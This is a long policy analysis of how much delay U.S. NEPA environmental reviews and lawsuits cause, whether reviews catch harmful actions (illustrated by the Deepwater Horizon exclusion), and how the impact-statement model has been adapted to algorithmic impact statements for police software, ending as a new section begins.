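Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews in 2023 and restricted NEPA lawsuits in 2026, mainly to get projects built sooner. The time these changes could save is hard to estimate because "NEPA delay" can mean the time an agency spends on its review, the time it later spends in court, or the time officials spend on extra studies because they fear losing a lawsuit. There are good figures for how long full impact statements take, patchier figures for lawsuits, and no reliable figures for the extra studies.

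### Time spent on review

The latest government-wide figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 full statements. The council measured the time from the notice of intent to the final statement.

| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
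| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Most of the improvement came before Congress created the two-year deadline in June 2023, so the deadline cannot explain it. Even in 2024, 59 percent of environmental impact statements took longer than two years.

*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) gives a much higher figure, an average of more than four years for an environmental review. The gap is mostly the difference between a mean and a median. If four reviews take two years each and a fifth takes twelve, the median is two years but the mean is four. CEQ's data also include some very long reviews, with 15 statements that took between 13 and 14 years. For 2021–2024, the median time from the notice of intent to the agency's decision was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8.

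As CEQ argues, the median is the better guide to how long a typical environmental impact statement takes. But a project's lenders also care about the chance of a twelve-year review, and anyone adding up the delay across the country needs the mean.

Both figures measure elapsed time, not the time officials spent working. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) did not subtract pauses, because agencies have not consistently recorded them. If a company changes its plans or runs out of money for a year, that year counts as review time. CEQ also counted only finished statements, so a review stuck since 2015 will not appear in the data until the agency completes it.

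Official durations can also leave out some of the delay. *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026) quotes Alex Herrgott, who led a federal permitting council in President Trump's first term, as saying that agencies used to make companies complete months of studies before the official start, which hid the true length of the process. He said this practice has ended. If so, official durations could rise even as companies wait less.

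The evidence on assessments is thinner. CEQ cites an average of 9.6 months for Department of Transportation assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023. This excludes assessments still unfinished at the end of 2023, so the true average is probably longer. Clean Air Task Force reports a median of 10 months for assessments of low-carbon energy projects, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 421 days (about 14 months) for standard assessments. Many dates are missing from its dataset.

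Categorical exclusions take days or weeks. Clean Air Task Force examined roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews, including those for fossil fuel projects, and found that 91 percent were exclusions. NEPA therefore causes little delay for most federal actions, but it delays a small number of large projects by years.

Some reviews have recently become much faster. Soraghan reports that the Interior Department approved one assessment after 14 days in May 2025, and that a White House spokesperson said Interior's full statements now take "28 days at most". Ted Boling, a former CEQ official, told him that the government had not released enough solid data to show whether permitting overall was faster.

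### Time spent in court

The Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that wants to limit NEPA lawsuits, has published two of the largest recent studies of them. One, *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), covers 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its assessment or statement.

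The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* (July 2025) added cases from district courts, the trial courts where most NEPA suits begin. That brought the total to more than 1,400. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. In 26 percent of rulings, judges found a legal flaw in the review and ordered the agency to revise or redo its analysis.

The Breakthrough Institute's companion website, *Navigating NEPA*, gives a median of 2.5 years. The three durations differ largely because each study used different start and end points.

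| Duration | From | To | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 years (mean) | Publication of the review | End of the appeal | Appeals only |
| 2.5 years (median) | Final agency approval | Final ruling | District and appeals |
| 19 months (median) | Court challenge | End of proceedings | District and appeals |

The longest of these periods, 4.2 years, includes the time before anyone sued, and a company may be building for part of it. The power line over the James River, for example, went up while its opponents were still in court. Even so, people often quote the whole period as the delay that a lawsuit causes. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) describes it as delay that litigation adds to a challenged project.

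Work usually stops during a lawsuit only if a judge orders it or the builder chooses to wait, so 19 months in court may cause less than 19 months of delay. Waiting is often sensible, because a bank may not lend money for a pipeline that a court could still block. In that case, a weak lawsuit can delay a project almost as long as a strong one. Liscow puts the median at 18 months even when the opponents lose.

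Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, criticized the 2024 study in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. His main objection was that appeals are only the second stage of most lawsuits. A study of appeals misses every case that the parties settled or dropped earlier, so it undercounts lawsuits and overestimates how long they last. It may also misstate which kinds of projects attract lawsuits, if lawsuits over some kinds are more likely to settle.

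The 2025 study addressed part of this objection by adding district court cases. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact*, Biber called it an improvement but noted that it still relied on decisions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Many suits end without such a decision, probably sooner than the rest, so the 19-month figure may still overstate how long suits last. Biber nonetheless considered the analysis of durations useful.

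He was much more critical of Breakthrough's inference from plaintiffs' low success rate that many suits are frivolous. He had argued on Legal Planet a few months earlier that both sides choose which cases to fight. If an agency settles whenever its review is clearly defective, judges mostly see cases it expects to win. Its win rate will then be high even if many of the complaints were justified. Agencies also do well in lawsuits under other laws, so an 80 percent win rate under NEPA may not be unusual.

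Another weakness of the 26 percent figure is that it counts rulings rather than lawsuits. A single lawsuit can produce several rulings, and an agency that loses the first may correct its review and win the rest. Most of the rulings will then favor the agency even though the lawsuit exposed a mistake.

### The Smokey Project

Breakthrough's main example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California. The Service worked with private landowners and a local conservation district. The plan included commercial thinning on 933 acres, controlled burning and mechanical thinning on 3,326, and habitat improvements on 1,678. In 2012 the Service completed its NEPA paperwork, which consisted of an assessment and a finding of no significant impact.

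Conservation Congress, a Montana group that often challenges the Service's forest projects, sued in September 2013, arguing that the Service had not done enough to protect the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 the district court agreed that the Service had violated NEPA by failing to take a hard look at the effects on the owl's habitat or to develop a reasonable range of alternatives. The judge halted the project until the Service supplied more information.

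The Service did so, and in March 2018 the court lifted the order. Conservation Congress appealed and lost in June 2019. In late summer 2020, before the work had properly begun, the August Complex fire burned more than a million acres, including the entire project area.

| Period | Approximate length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 – February 2017 | 41 months | The parties waited for the first ruling |
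| February 2017 – March 2018 | 13 months | The court's order stopped the project |
| March 2018 – June 2019 | 15 months | Conservation Congress appealed |
| June 2019 – August 2020 | 14 months | The appeal was over; the fire then broke out |

The longest wait was for the first ruling. If the court had found the mistake in six months, it could have given the owl the same protection and left the Service several years to thin the forest. The Service could also have avoided the order by studying the owl's habitat properly in 2012.

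Breakthrough mentions a court order stopping the project only in the second period. The Service may have held back before and after that period for fear of losing in court, but no lawsuit stood in the way for more than a year after the appeal. The account does not explain that gap.

The Breakthrough Institute concedes that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to the fire, yet it concludes that the group's lawsuit "likely did more damage" to the owl's habitat than the Service's work could have. That conclusion depends on knowing the delay's effect. Thinning might have saved the trees in the project area, or a fire of that size might have burned them anyway. The project covered less than 1 percent of the land that burned.

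The case shows that a lawsuit over a project meant to protect a forest can be dangerous, because the forest may burn during the delay. But it is a poor example of a frivolous suit, because in one of the three rulings the court found a defect that the agency then had to fix. If Breakthrough's dataset includes all three, it would show two wins for the agency and one loss.

### How often opponents sue

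Estimates of how often NEPA leads to a lawsuit range from a tiny fraction of 1 percent to more than half. Researchers get such different answers mainly because they divide the lawsuits by different numbers of projects.

The Stegner Center, an environmental law center at the University of Utah, reports that only 0.5 percent of NEPA decisions end up in court. Its figures draw on the work of John Ruple. In an earlier article, he and Kayla Race reviewed 1,499 federal cases and concluded that the burden of NEPA lawsuits "may be overstated".

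Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 projects that completed full environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 percent of them before construction, and 89 percent of those suits included a NEPA claim.

Both findings can be true. Full statements make up about 1 percent of reviews, but in Breakthrough's 2025 study they accounted for 37 percent of district court rulings and 42 percent of appellate ones. Suppose agencies complete 10,000 reviews and opponents sue over 50 of them, or 0.5 percent. If lawsuits divide in the same way as the district court rulings, the result looks like this:

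| Level of review | Reviews | Lawsuits | Share that opponents challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full statements | 100 | About 19 | 19% |
| Assessments and exclusions | 9,900 | About 31 | 0.3% |
| All reviews | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

This is only a rough illustration, since one lawsuit can lead to several rulings. But it shows how lawsuits can be very rare across all NEPA reviews and still challenge nearly one in five full impact statements. An official deciding whether to write an assessment for a snow fence can mostly ignore the risk of a suit, but the builder of a large pipeline has to plan for one.

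The overall litigation rate of 0.5 percent is also less certain than it looks. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* cites an average of more than 100 NEPA cases a year, and 100 cases at that rate would imply about 20,000 decisions. If agencies use categorical exclusions hundreds of thousands of times a year, the true rate is closer to 0.05 percent.

The litigation rate is even lower for exclusions alone. Bennon and Wilson quote the law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, who found "little evidence that litigation under NEPA is out of control". Agencies use hundreds of thousands of exclusions a year, and Adelman and Glicksman counted fewer than 15 district court cases a year against them. Even at 200,000 exclusions a year, that would be fewer than one lawsuit for every 13,000. Some exclusions may have gone unchallenged only because they left little public record.

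Estimates of how often projects are challenged in court also vary within a single type of project. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* finds that opponents challenged a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full environmental impact statements. Bennon and Wilson found rates of nearly two-thirds for solar and 38 percent for wind. The two studies differ on which type is challenged more often, so the estimates evidently depend a good deal on which projects are studied. In both, the rates are high enough to worry an investor.

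These figures apply only to projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. According to the Clean Air Task Force, about 95 percent of installed solar capacity is on private land, and the vast majority of solar projects need no NEPA decision. It cites earlier research that fewer than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 required a full statement. If 5 percent of solar projects needed one and two-thirds of those drew lawsuits, about 3 percent of all solar projects would be challenged in court. Those projects would tend to be large, so their share of the country's solar power would be higher than 3 percent.

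Biber suggests a better approach, which is to take every proposed project of one kind, such as transmission lines, and record what type of review each one gets, whether opponents sue and whether it gets built. This would settle much of the argument about rates, but it would miss the projects that companies never propose because they expect a lawsuit.

### Extra work for fear of court

The threat of a lawsuit can cause delay even if nobody sues. Since courts mostly punish omissions, opponents use their comments to point out gaps, and officials try to leave none. Bennon and Wilson call this "litigation proofing".

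A biologist who is confident that a pipeline won't affect the bats in a nearby cave could say so in a paragraph. But a cautious agency lawyer may ask for a full survey, because the survey adds a few months while losing a lawsuit over the bats could add years. If the bats are safe, the survey has not improved the decision.

Environmental impact statements have grown longer. Most of the 423 that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 were under 15 pages. From 2013 to 2018, final statements averaged 661 pages, plus appendices averaging 1,042 pages.

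Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason the average has risen. Agencies completed 1,776 statements in 1976, according to CEQ, but no more than 167 a year from 2010 to 2018. If small projects now get an assessment or an exclusion instead, the remaining statements cover larger and more complicated projects, and the average would rise even if officials were no more cautious than before. Scientists can also measure many effects today that they could not measure in 1971.

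Comparisons within one agency are more informative. An early study of the Army Corps of Engineers, cited by Bennon and Wilson, found that staff put more than twice as much effort into impact statements for controversial projects as into others. Corps districts that had already faced a NEPA lawsuit also put in more effort than average. We would expect this if officials write statements to survive a court challenge. But controversial projects may also do more harm, which would justify more study, and districts with harder projects may attract more lawsuits.

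Ruple and his colleagues found that Forest Service staff in every region voiced prominent concern about avoiding lawsuits at meetings on how the Service makes decisions. These accounts are good evidence that staff fear lawsuits, but they don't show how many pages or months that fear adds to reviews.

The page limits of 2023 offer a partial test. Clean Air Task Force compared energy-related documents from before and after Congress passed them.

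| | Before the limits | After the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full statements, mean length | 317 pages | 269 pages |
| Full statements, median length | 260 pages | 212 pages |
| Assessments | Mostly within 75 pages already | Little change; 83% within 75 pages |

These lengths are far below the 661-page average partly because the Clean Air Task Force counted every 500 words as a page and left out maps, tables and other graphics. It also looked only at energy projects.

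After the page limits took effect, 32 percent of full statements were within the 150-page limit, another 33 percent were within the 300 pages allowed for extraordinarily complex proposals, and 35 percent were longer. Many of these reviews had probably begun before the limits existed, so later ones may comply more often.

The Clean Air Task Force did not count appendices, though, so the shorter statements may reflect less work or only a shift of material into the appendices.

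The fear of a lawsuit can change a project as well as its paperwork. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a highway under the city, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset harm or win over possible opponents. Bennon and Wilson cite an estimate that these accounted for half the project's cost. Some of that money surely bought real benefits for people living near the construction, so it was not all waste, but no study of court cases would record the expense.

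In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, a review of the evidence, Bagley (2026) concludes that defensive measures by agencies and developers account for most of the costs of federal permitting under NEPA and other laws. He therefore expects little from time limits or shorter filing deadlines and more from reforms that reduce the risk of a bad outcome in court. Breakthrough's data support him on filing deadlines, since opponents typically sued within six months of final approval anyway.

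Bagley's claim about "most" of the costs is a judgment, because he also says that existing research can't reliably estimate the total. It can't count the projects that companies abandoned or redesigned in advance, and officials might do many of the same studies without the law. But his explanation is plausible, because the fear of a lawsuit can affect every large project an agency reviews, beyond the one being sued over.

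The 2026 act may provide a better test, because losing a NEPA case will now seldom stop a project. If fear of lawsuits was the main reason for long statements, they should get shorter. But the page limits also affect length, so a simple comparison over time wouldn't isolate the effect of that fear. Researchers could instead compare projects that opponents can still stop under another law, such as the Endangered Species Act, with projects that they can't. If the second group's documents and appendices shrink faster, fear of lawsuits was probably an important cause.

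Some of the defensive work may also be useful, since the bat survey might show that the biologist was wrong. Biber notes that the threat of a lawsuit can make projects better or worse even when nobody sues, and neither the page counts nor the court records can show which happens more often.

### Staff, money and other causes

Defenders of NEPA argue that critics blame the law for delays that have other causes. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumptions that federal reviews and permits cause most delays and that opponents routinely use environmental lawsuits to obstruct infrastructure. The Center for Progressive Reform likewise concludes that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project.

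Financing, agency staffing, poor coordination between agencies, supply chains and local opposition also delay projects, according to Clean Air Task Force. A transmission line that has its permit may still wait two years for a transformer. If the review and the wait for equipment overlap, speeding up the review may not finish the line any sooner.

Delay from understaffing is harder to separate from delay caused by NEPA. Suppose an assessment needs three months of work, but the office has one biologist and a long queue, so the company waits a year. A critic of NEPA can correctly say that there would have been no wait without the law, and a defender can correctly say that enough biologists would have cut the wait to three months. Whether to remove the requirement or hire more biologists depends on how much the assessment is worth, which we can't learn by measuring delay.

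The distinction between waiting time and working time also matters when people review an AI system's decisions. If a review takes ten minutes but the decision sits in a queue for three days, shortening the form will hardly help. The organization needs more reviewers or fewer escalated decisions. It can learn this only by recording the two times separately, which federal agencies have generally not done.

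Some of the time also passes after the study is finished. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the average gap between completing the NEPA documents and approving a gas pipeline fell by 76 days, from 178 under President Biden to 102 under President Trump, according to an analysis that Soraghan reports. The pipeline industry's representative stressed that this time was saved after the environmental reviews were complete.

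Bennon and Wilson found that energy sectors with more private financing had shorter reviews and completed more of their projects than publicly financed transport, but also had more lawsuits and cancellations. A private company loses money while it waits, so it has reason to push a review along and to give up early on a project that looks hopeless. Fewer than half of the 355 projects were operating when the study ended, and a canceled project may have failed for reasons unrelated to its impact statement.

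NEPA's effect on construction costs is also hard to isolate. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, whose work Bennon and Wilson summarize, found that spending per mile on interstate-era freeways more than tripled between 1956 and 1993, after inflation. Material and labor prices hardly changed. Most of the increase came after 1970, when NEPA took effect, and it went along with rising incomes and house prices. Brooks and Liscow think residents gained more power to demand changes, such as tunnels or routes that bend around neighborhoods. NEPA gave them some of that power, but so did other environmental laws and a wider movement of citizens' groups in the same years, and the cost figures can't be used to separate their effects.

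## Does the process catch harmful actions and change them?

NEPA is supposed to reveal harmful effects before an agency acts. Its best-known failure to do so involved a categorical exclusion.

On April 20, 2010, BP lost control of its exploratory Macondo well, beneath nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked before workers capped the well in mid-July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department bureau that regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier without writing an environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement.

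### Four reviews before the spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had studied drilling in the Gulf at length, but mostly before anyone proposed the well that caused the 2010 spill. Alexander (2011) counts four reviews in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a Congressional Research Service report.

| Date | Decision | Level of review | Spill that MMS analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Five-year national leasing program | Full statement | About 1,500 barrels from a platform |
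| April 2007 | 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf | Full statement | 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | The sale that included BP's tract | Assessment | Relied on the earlier statement |
| Spring 2009 | BP's exploration plan | Exclusion | None |

MMS used another exclusion for the drilling permits. It approved the last of them on April 15, 2010, the day BP applied for it and five days before the explosion.

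The 4,600-barrel figure was MMS's estimate of the most likely size of a large spill, based on past spills in U.S. waters. In the same statement, MMS put the chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years at more than 99 percent. It also excluded the 1979 Ixtoc I blowout from its probabilities because that well was in Mexican waters. Ixtoc had leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months in the same gulf, so it was probably the most relevant example MMS had.

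BP estimated that a worst-case spill at Macondo would release 162,000 barrels a day, about 35 times as much each day as the entire 4,600-barrel spill MMS considered. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), one MMS office compared BP's estimate with the company's cleanup capacity while other staff did the NEPA review. The estimate never appeared in the NEPA documents.

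MMS did not analyze a spill in 2009 because it had already analyzed spills in 2007. But courts had accepted limited analysis at the leasing stage because they expected agencies to look more closely once a company wanted to drill. Each review was brief because it relied on the other. Legal Planet's *Heads in sand oil in water* (2010) similarly criticizes MMS for using broad impact statements, which contained only "the most minimal and optimistic analysis" of a spill, to justify having no spill analysis for the site.

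Alexander adds that an agency that wants to rely on an earlier study is supposed to use tiering, not an exclusion.

### A wrong class or a missed exception?

The exclusion covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf. Alexander traces it to 1978 guidelines, while the Council on Environmental Quality dates the exclusions MMS used to 1981 and 1986. MMS generally justified its exclusions by saying that past analyses had led it to expect "negligible to non-existent" effects from common operations.

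Alexander suggests that a 1978 law may also have played a part. Congress called for at least one full statement on oil production plans in each of the other offshore regions but exempted the Gulf, partly to limit red tape, though that provision didn't mention exploration. The 30-day deadline for MMS to decide on an exploration plan may be another reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because MMS did write assessments for exploration plans in the Arctic.

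One explanation of the failure is that the class was wrong, because the exclusion stayed the same while the work changed a great deal. By 1986, companies had drilled at least 330 Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. By 2010, the total was 3,754, and companies had been drilling at 3,000 to 5,000 feet only since the late 1990s.

Regular reviews of the exclusion might not have solved this. Even counting Macondo, more than 99.9 percent of those deepwater wells caused no spill on that scale, so an agency could truthfully say such wells "normally" didn't cause one. The wells were dangerous because a single failure could do enormous harm. An agency that considers only how often an excluded action does harm will overlook this kind of risk.

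The other explanation is that the class was acceptable but MMS missed an exception. The exclusion did not apply to facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or to those using "new or unusual technology". Interior's separate list of extraordinary circumstances included highly uncertain effects and harm to endangered species. In the Macondo papers, MMS explicitly addressed only the exceptions for archaeological sites and seabed animals that live on chemicals instead of sunlight.

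These explanations call for different repairs. If the class is wrong, the agency has to rewrite or abolish it. If officials missed an exception, they need a better check and a written reason for each exception they reject. Macondo probably called for both, partly because the word "untested" applies less to deep water with each well drilled, even if nobody has learned how to stop a blowout at that depth.

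MMS knew about that gap. In a 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling, it estimated that regaining control of a blowout could take 60 to 120 days and called for more research. It then decided that none of the research was important enough to delay drilling decisions. Scientists published several relevant studies in the following years, but MMS did not incorporate them into its 2007 reviews.

A longer review might not have prevented the blowout. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in 2011 that the disaster was preventable and traced its immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. An assessment written a year before the blowout would probably not have caught those mistakes.

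However, an assessment might have exposed how poorly prepared everyone was for a long spill. The commission noted that cleanup crews had limited success with the same kinds of floating barriers, dispersants and skimmers used after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill 21 years earlier.

### What the government changed

The Council on Environmental Quality's recommendations included studying individual deepwater wells more carefully, analyzing catastrophic spills even when they are unlikely, and reconsidering the exclusions. The Council did not judge whether each of MMS's analyses was adequate.

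In June 2010, Interior began requiring companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios. On August 16, the day the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued its report, Interior suspended the exclusion for plans that used a seabed blowout preventer, a device meant to seal a well in an emergency. CEQ expected the bureau to write assessments for deepwater exploration plans for the foreseeable future. Interior also announced a new environmental study of the Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report*.

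Interior restricted the use of the exclusion within four months of the explosion, and the bureau opened a formal review of its offshore exclusions that October. In 2024 the website of one of the bureau's successors, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), still described the exclusions from the 1980s as the existing ones. BOEM said that it checks for extraordinary circumstances before using them.

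### Do larger projects get more study?

One well can't show how often agencies choose too low a level of review. A broader test is whether the actions likely to do the most damage get the most study. Researchers rarely have data on damage, so they usually have to compare projects by size.

Clean Air Task Force found that 91 percent of 31,508 energy-related reviews were exclusions. About 98 percent of the reviews came from the Department of Energy, where 96 percent were exclusions, and the Bureau of Land Management, where 87 percent were. The data include few reviews from BOEM, so they provide little evidence about decisions like the one on Macondo. Many of the exclusions covered paperwork or research grants, so the overall rate does not mean that 91 percent of energy construction skips closer study.

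Solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get an environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. For example, agencies used categorical exclusions for research funding on combining solar panels with farming, but looked more closely at the 200-megawatt Arrow Canyon project in Nevada. Some exclusions are listed with capacities above 500 megawatts, but according to Clean Air Task Force, these covered actions such as power line approvals and minor changes, and the capacity was that of an associated solar plant.

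We'd expect this pattern if agencies were sorting projects sensibly. But some of it is automatic, because an exclusion with a size limit can't cover a larger project. The pattern may therefore show that officials obey the limits without showing that the limits are set at the right size.

GAO's *Use of Categorical Exclusions for Vegetation Management Projects* (2006) reports a similar pattern in the national forests. The Forest Service had no nationwide records of these projects for 2003 through 2005, so GAO surveyed all 155 forests. The forests had approved 3,018 projects in those years, such as thinning and timber harvests. About 28 percent of the projects had an environmental assessment or a full impact statement, but those projects covered 3.4 million of the 6.3 million total acres.

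The averages below are approximate, because they come from GAO's rounded figures.

| Basis for approval | Projects | Acres | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or full statement | About 845 | 3.4 million | 4,000 acres |
| Older exclusion, for improving timber or wildlife habitat | About 1,090 | 2.4 million | 2,200 acres |
| Four exclusions created in 2003 | About 1,090 | 0.5 million | 460 acres |

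The Forest Service generally studied larger projects more closely. The Ouachita National Forest, in Arkansas and Oklahoma, categorically excluded 119 projects that averaged about 840 acres and wrote environmental assessments for 44 that averaged about 6,800 acres.

The four newer exclusions had acreage limits, but GAO mentions none for the older one. About 8 percent of the projects under the older exclusion, nearly 90, covered 5,000 acres or more, making each larger than the average project that got an assessment or a full statement. They may still have been harmless, since lightly clearing brush across 5,000 acres can do less damage than cutting down 200 acres of old trees.

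GAO could not determine whether the excluded projects had significant effects, individually or together, and said that doing so would take more information over a longer period. It would also require someone to revisit the forests, and agencies seldom follow up on excluded actions.

Inspectors could visit a random sample instead of every site. If they visited 300 of the roughly 2,200 excluded projects and found no significant harm at any of them, the Service could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the excluded projects had caused significant harm. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor exclusion.

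A random sample works much less well for rare disasters. A sample of 300 of the Gulf's 3,754 deepwater wells would have had about an 8 percent chance of including Macondo. To find that kind of risk, an agency has to ask what would happen if a well failed.

### Splitting, stretching and lost promises

Agencies can also choose too low a level of review on purpose. They can split a large project into small ones, stretch an exclusion to cover an action it doesn't fit, or rely on protective measures that nobody checks. There are clear examples of the first two and some evidence on the third, but little evidence of how common any of them is.

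The best example of possible splitting is the Eldorado National Forest, where the Forest Service planned at least 15 separate projects under one exclusion. This doesn't prove evasion, since a forest may have several areas that need thinning. An unusual number of projects just below a limit would be stronger evidence. Projects under the newer exclusions averaged 460 acres, which doesn't suggest such a pattern, but the limits ranged from 70 to 4,500 acres, so projects could still be clustered just below their own limits. Researchers would need to compare each project with the limit that applied to it.

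Stretching an exclusion to cover an action that doesn't clearly qualify is harder to detect. Clean Air Task Force warns against doing this to save time, but says its dataset can't reveal it because the records don't show how good an agency's reasoning was.

Court cases provide a few examples. Alexander describes a 2002 case in which MMS had used an exclusion to keep 36 oil leases off California from expiring. The Ninth Circuit found that MMS had not documented its use of the exclusion and had failed to consider some exceptions that might have applied. But opponents challenge very few exclusions in court, and they presumably pick the weakest, so we can't infer the overall rate from these cases.

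The evidence on mitigation comes from the Gulf, where MMS relied on protective measures when it predicted limited harm to tourism, fisheries and endangered species in its broad impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) found that MMS did not consistently mention those measures in later reviews. In 2000 MMS also proposed evaluating ways to prevent and contain spills, but these did not appear in the later reviews or lease conditions for Macondo. CEQ noted that MMS did enforce the commitments it had made, so the omissions are stronger evidence of poor record-keeping than of a failure to keep commitments.

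The same weakness could affect a mitigated FONSI, because if the next official can't find a promise, nobody will check whether it was kept. CEQ recommended that the bureau track every commitment from the first broad statement to the decision on each site.

### Does review change what agencies do?

In the 1989 ski resort case, the Supreme Court expected NEPA's procedures to affect agencies' decisions. An Arctic drilling plan provides some support for that expectation. MMS reviewed exploration in the Beaufort Sea, off northern Alaska, in nearly the same sequence as in the Gulf, but it wrote an assessment for the exploration plan. Experts had warned of significant harm to polar bears and whales. The Ninth Circuit ruled that MMS had not taken a hard look, and MMS withdrew its approval.

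This case is a useful comparison with Macondo because the same agency made the same type of decision. The assessment gave opponents an analysis to challenge. But the Arctic is a different environment, and it took a lawsuit to change the outcome. We also can't tell from this case whether stopping the plan was wise.

Smaller changes are probably more common. By 2007, MMS had a list of more than 120 standard protective measures that it could attach to offshore plans, covering matters such as air quality, poisonous gas and archaeological sites. The list came from conditions that its reviewers had applied repeatedly. Making a company move an anchor away from a shipwreck improves the project, even if the change gets no publicity.

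Skeptics can reply that these are minor adjustments to decisions the agency has already made. On this view, officials study what is easy to fix and make optimistic assumptions about anything that might stop the project. Macondo fits this view well. MMS's reviewers looked closely at shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but did not analyze what a blowout at the well would do.

Comparing MMS's forecasts with the disaster also supports the skeptics, up to a point.

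| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How large would a big spill be? | Most likely 4,600 barrels (2007) | About 4.9 million barrels leaked |
| How long would it take to control a deepwater blowout? | 60 to 120 days (2000) | Almost three months |
| What would the oil do? | Break down before reaching shore, with "minimal" effects (2007) | It washed ashore and did enormous damage |

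The 2000 forecast was quite good, so part of the problem was that MMS did not act on useful information it had. The table is also a biased sample, because nobody would make one for a well that worked. A proper audit would choose projects before anyone knew how they turned out, then compare the forecasts with measurements taken years later. It would also have to count forecasts too vague to check. In the five-year statement, for example, MMS often said only that the harm would depend on the size and timing of the spill.

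Defenders of NEPA can reasonably reply to skeptics that companies often improve projects before anyone publishes a document. A developer that knows building on a wetland will mean a long review may choose a drier site before applying. The assessment will then describe a fairly harmless project, and a reader may conclude that the review achieved nothing.

Research on public comments can't settle this. Stava and colleagues studied how far such comments influence federal decisions in a 2025 paper in *Environmental Research Letters*, but comments can account only for changes made after outsiders learn of a plan. Earlier changes leave little trace, which makes the defenders' claim plausible but very hard to disprove. Companies may also redesign projects to avoid review without making them safer, for example by staying just under an acreage limit.

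Researchers could test the claim that assessments improve projects by saving a company's first serious plan and comparing it with the version the agency approves. The Gulf could provide a natural comparison, since deepwater exploration plans moved from exclusions toward assessments after August 2010. If the claim is right, plans should have changed more between application and approval after that date. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the assessments from that of the new safety rules, which came at about the same time. The comparison would be easier for an AI system, because its operator could save every proposal before a reviewer, or the expectation of review, had changed it.

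## How has the NEPA model been applied to algorithms and AI?

The first proposals to adapt NEPA to algorithms copied the full impact statement but not the sorting that comes before it. Canada, the United States and the European Union have since written rules that sort AI systems by risk. U.S. federal agencies have also begun to use AI in their NEPA reviews.

### Impact statements for police software

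Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, worried that the software would send police disproportionately into communities of color, and that departments were buying it without finding out whether it would. He proposed that a department write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting it.

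He started from the six requirements for studying alternatives in CEQ's regulations at the time, and kept five. The department would have to:

- evaluate all reasonable alternatives, such as software trained on different data;
- describe each one in enough detail for outsiders to compare them;
- consider not adopting the software at all;
- name its preferred option in a draft;
- include ways to reduce the harm.

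The sixth covered alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, which seldom matter when a police department chooses its own software.

The department would explain its design choices, then measure how well each option worked and how unequally it affected different groups. It would not have to explain why an algorithm produced a particular result, which may be impossible, so the proposal is practical for software that nobody fully understands.

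Selbst insisted that the study come before any spending, because an official who has already paid for the software will probably help write the statement and will not want to find that the money was wasted. He also kept two rounds of public comment, one on what to study and one on the draft.

His example of mitigation was a list of people whom Chicago's software flagged as likely to be involved in crime. The city originally planned to offer them social services, but used the list to choose people for closer surveillance. A police department that justified its software by promising those services would have had the same problem as an agency that issues a mitigated FONSI and doesn't monitor the mitigation.

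Selbst wanted courts to go further than they do under NEPA and review the department's choice as well as its procedure. He accepted that this review would be limited, because people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair and judges have no agreed standard to apply. He also conceded that a mainly procedural duty would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate.

The proposal has no exclusions or short assessments, so every department that wanted the software would have to write the full statement. Departments could not use a mitigated finding of no significant impact (FONSI), which critics of NEPA describe as an easy way to avoid the full study. Requiring a full statement every time is reasonable for one kind of software with a known danger, but a government could not do it for every program it runs.

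### A wider proposal for public agencies

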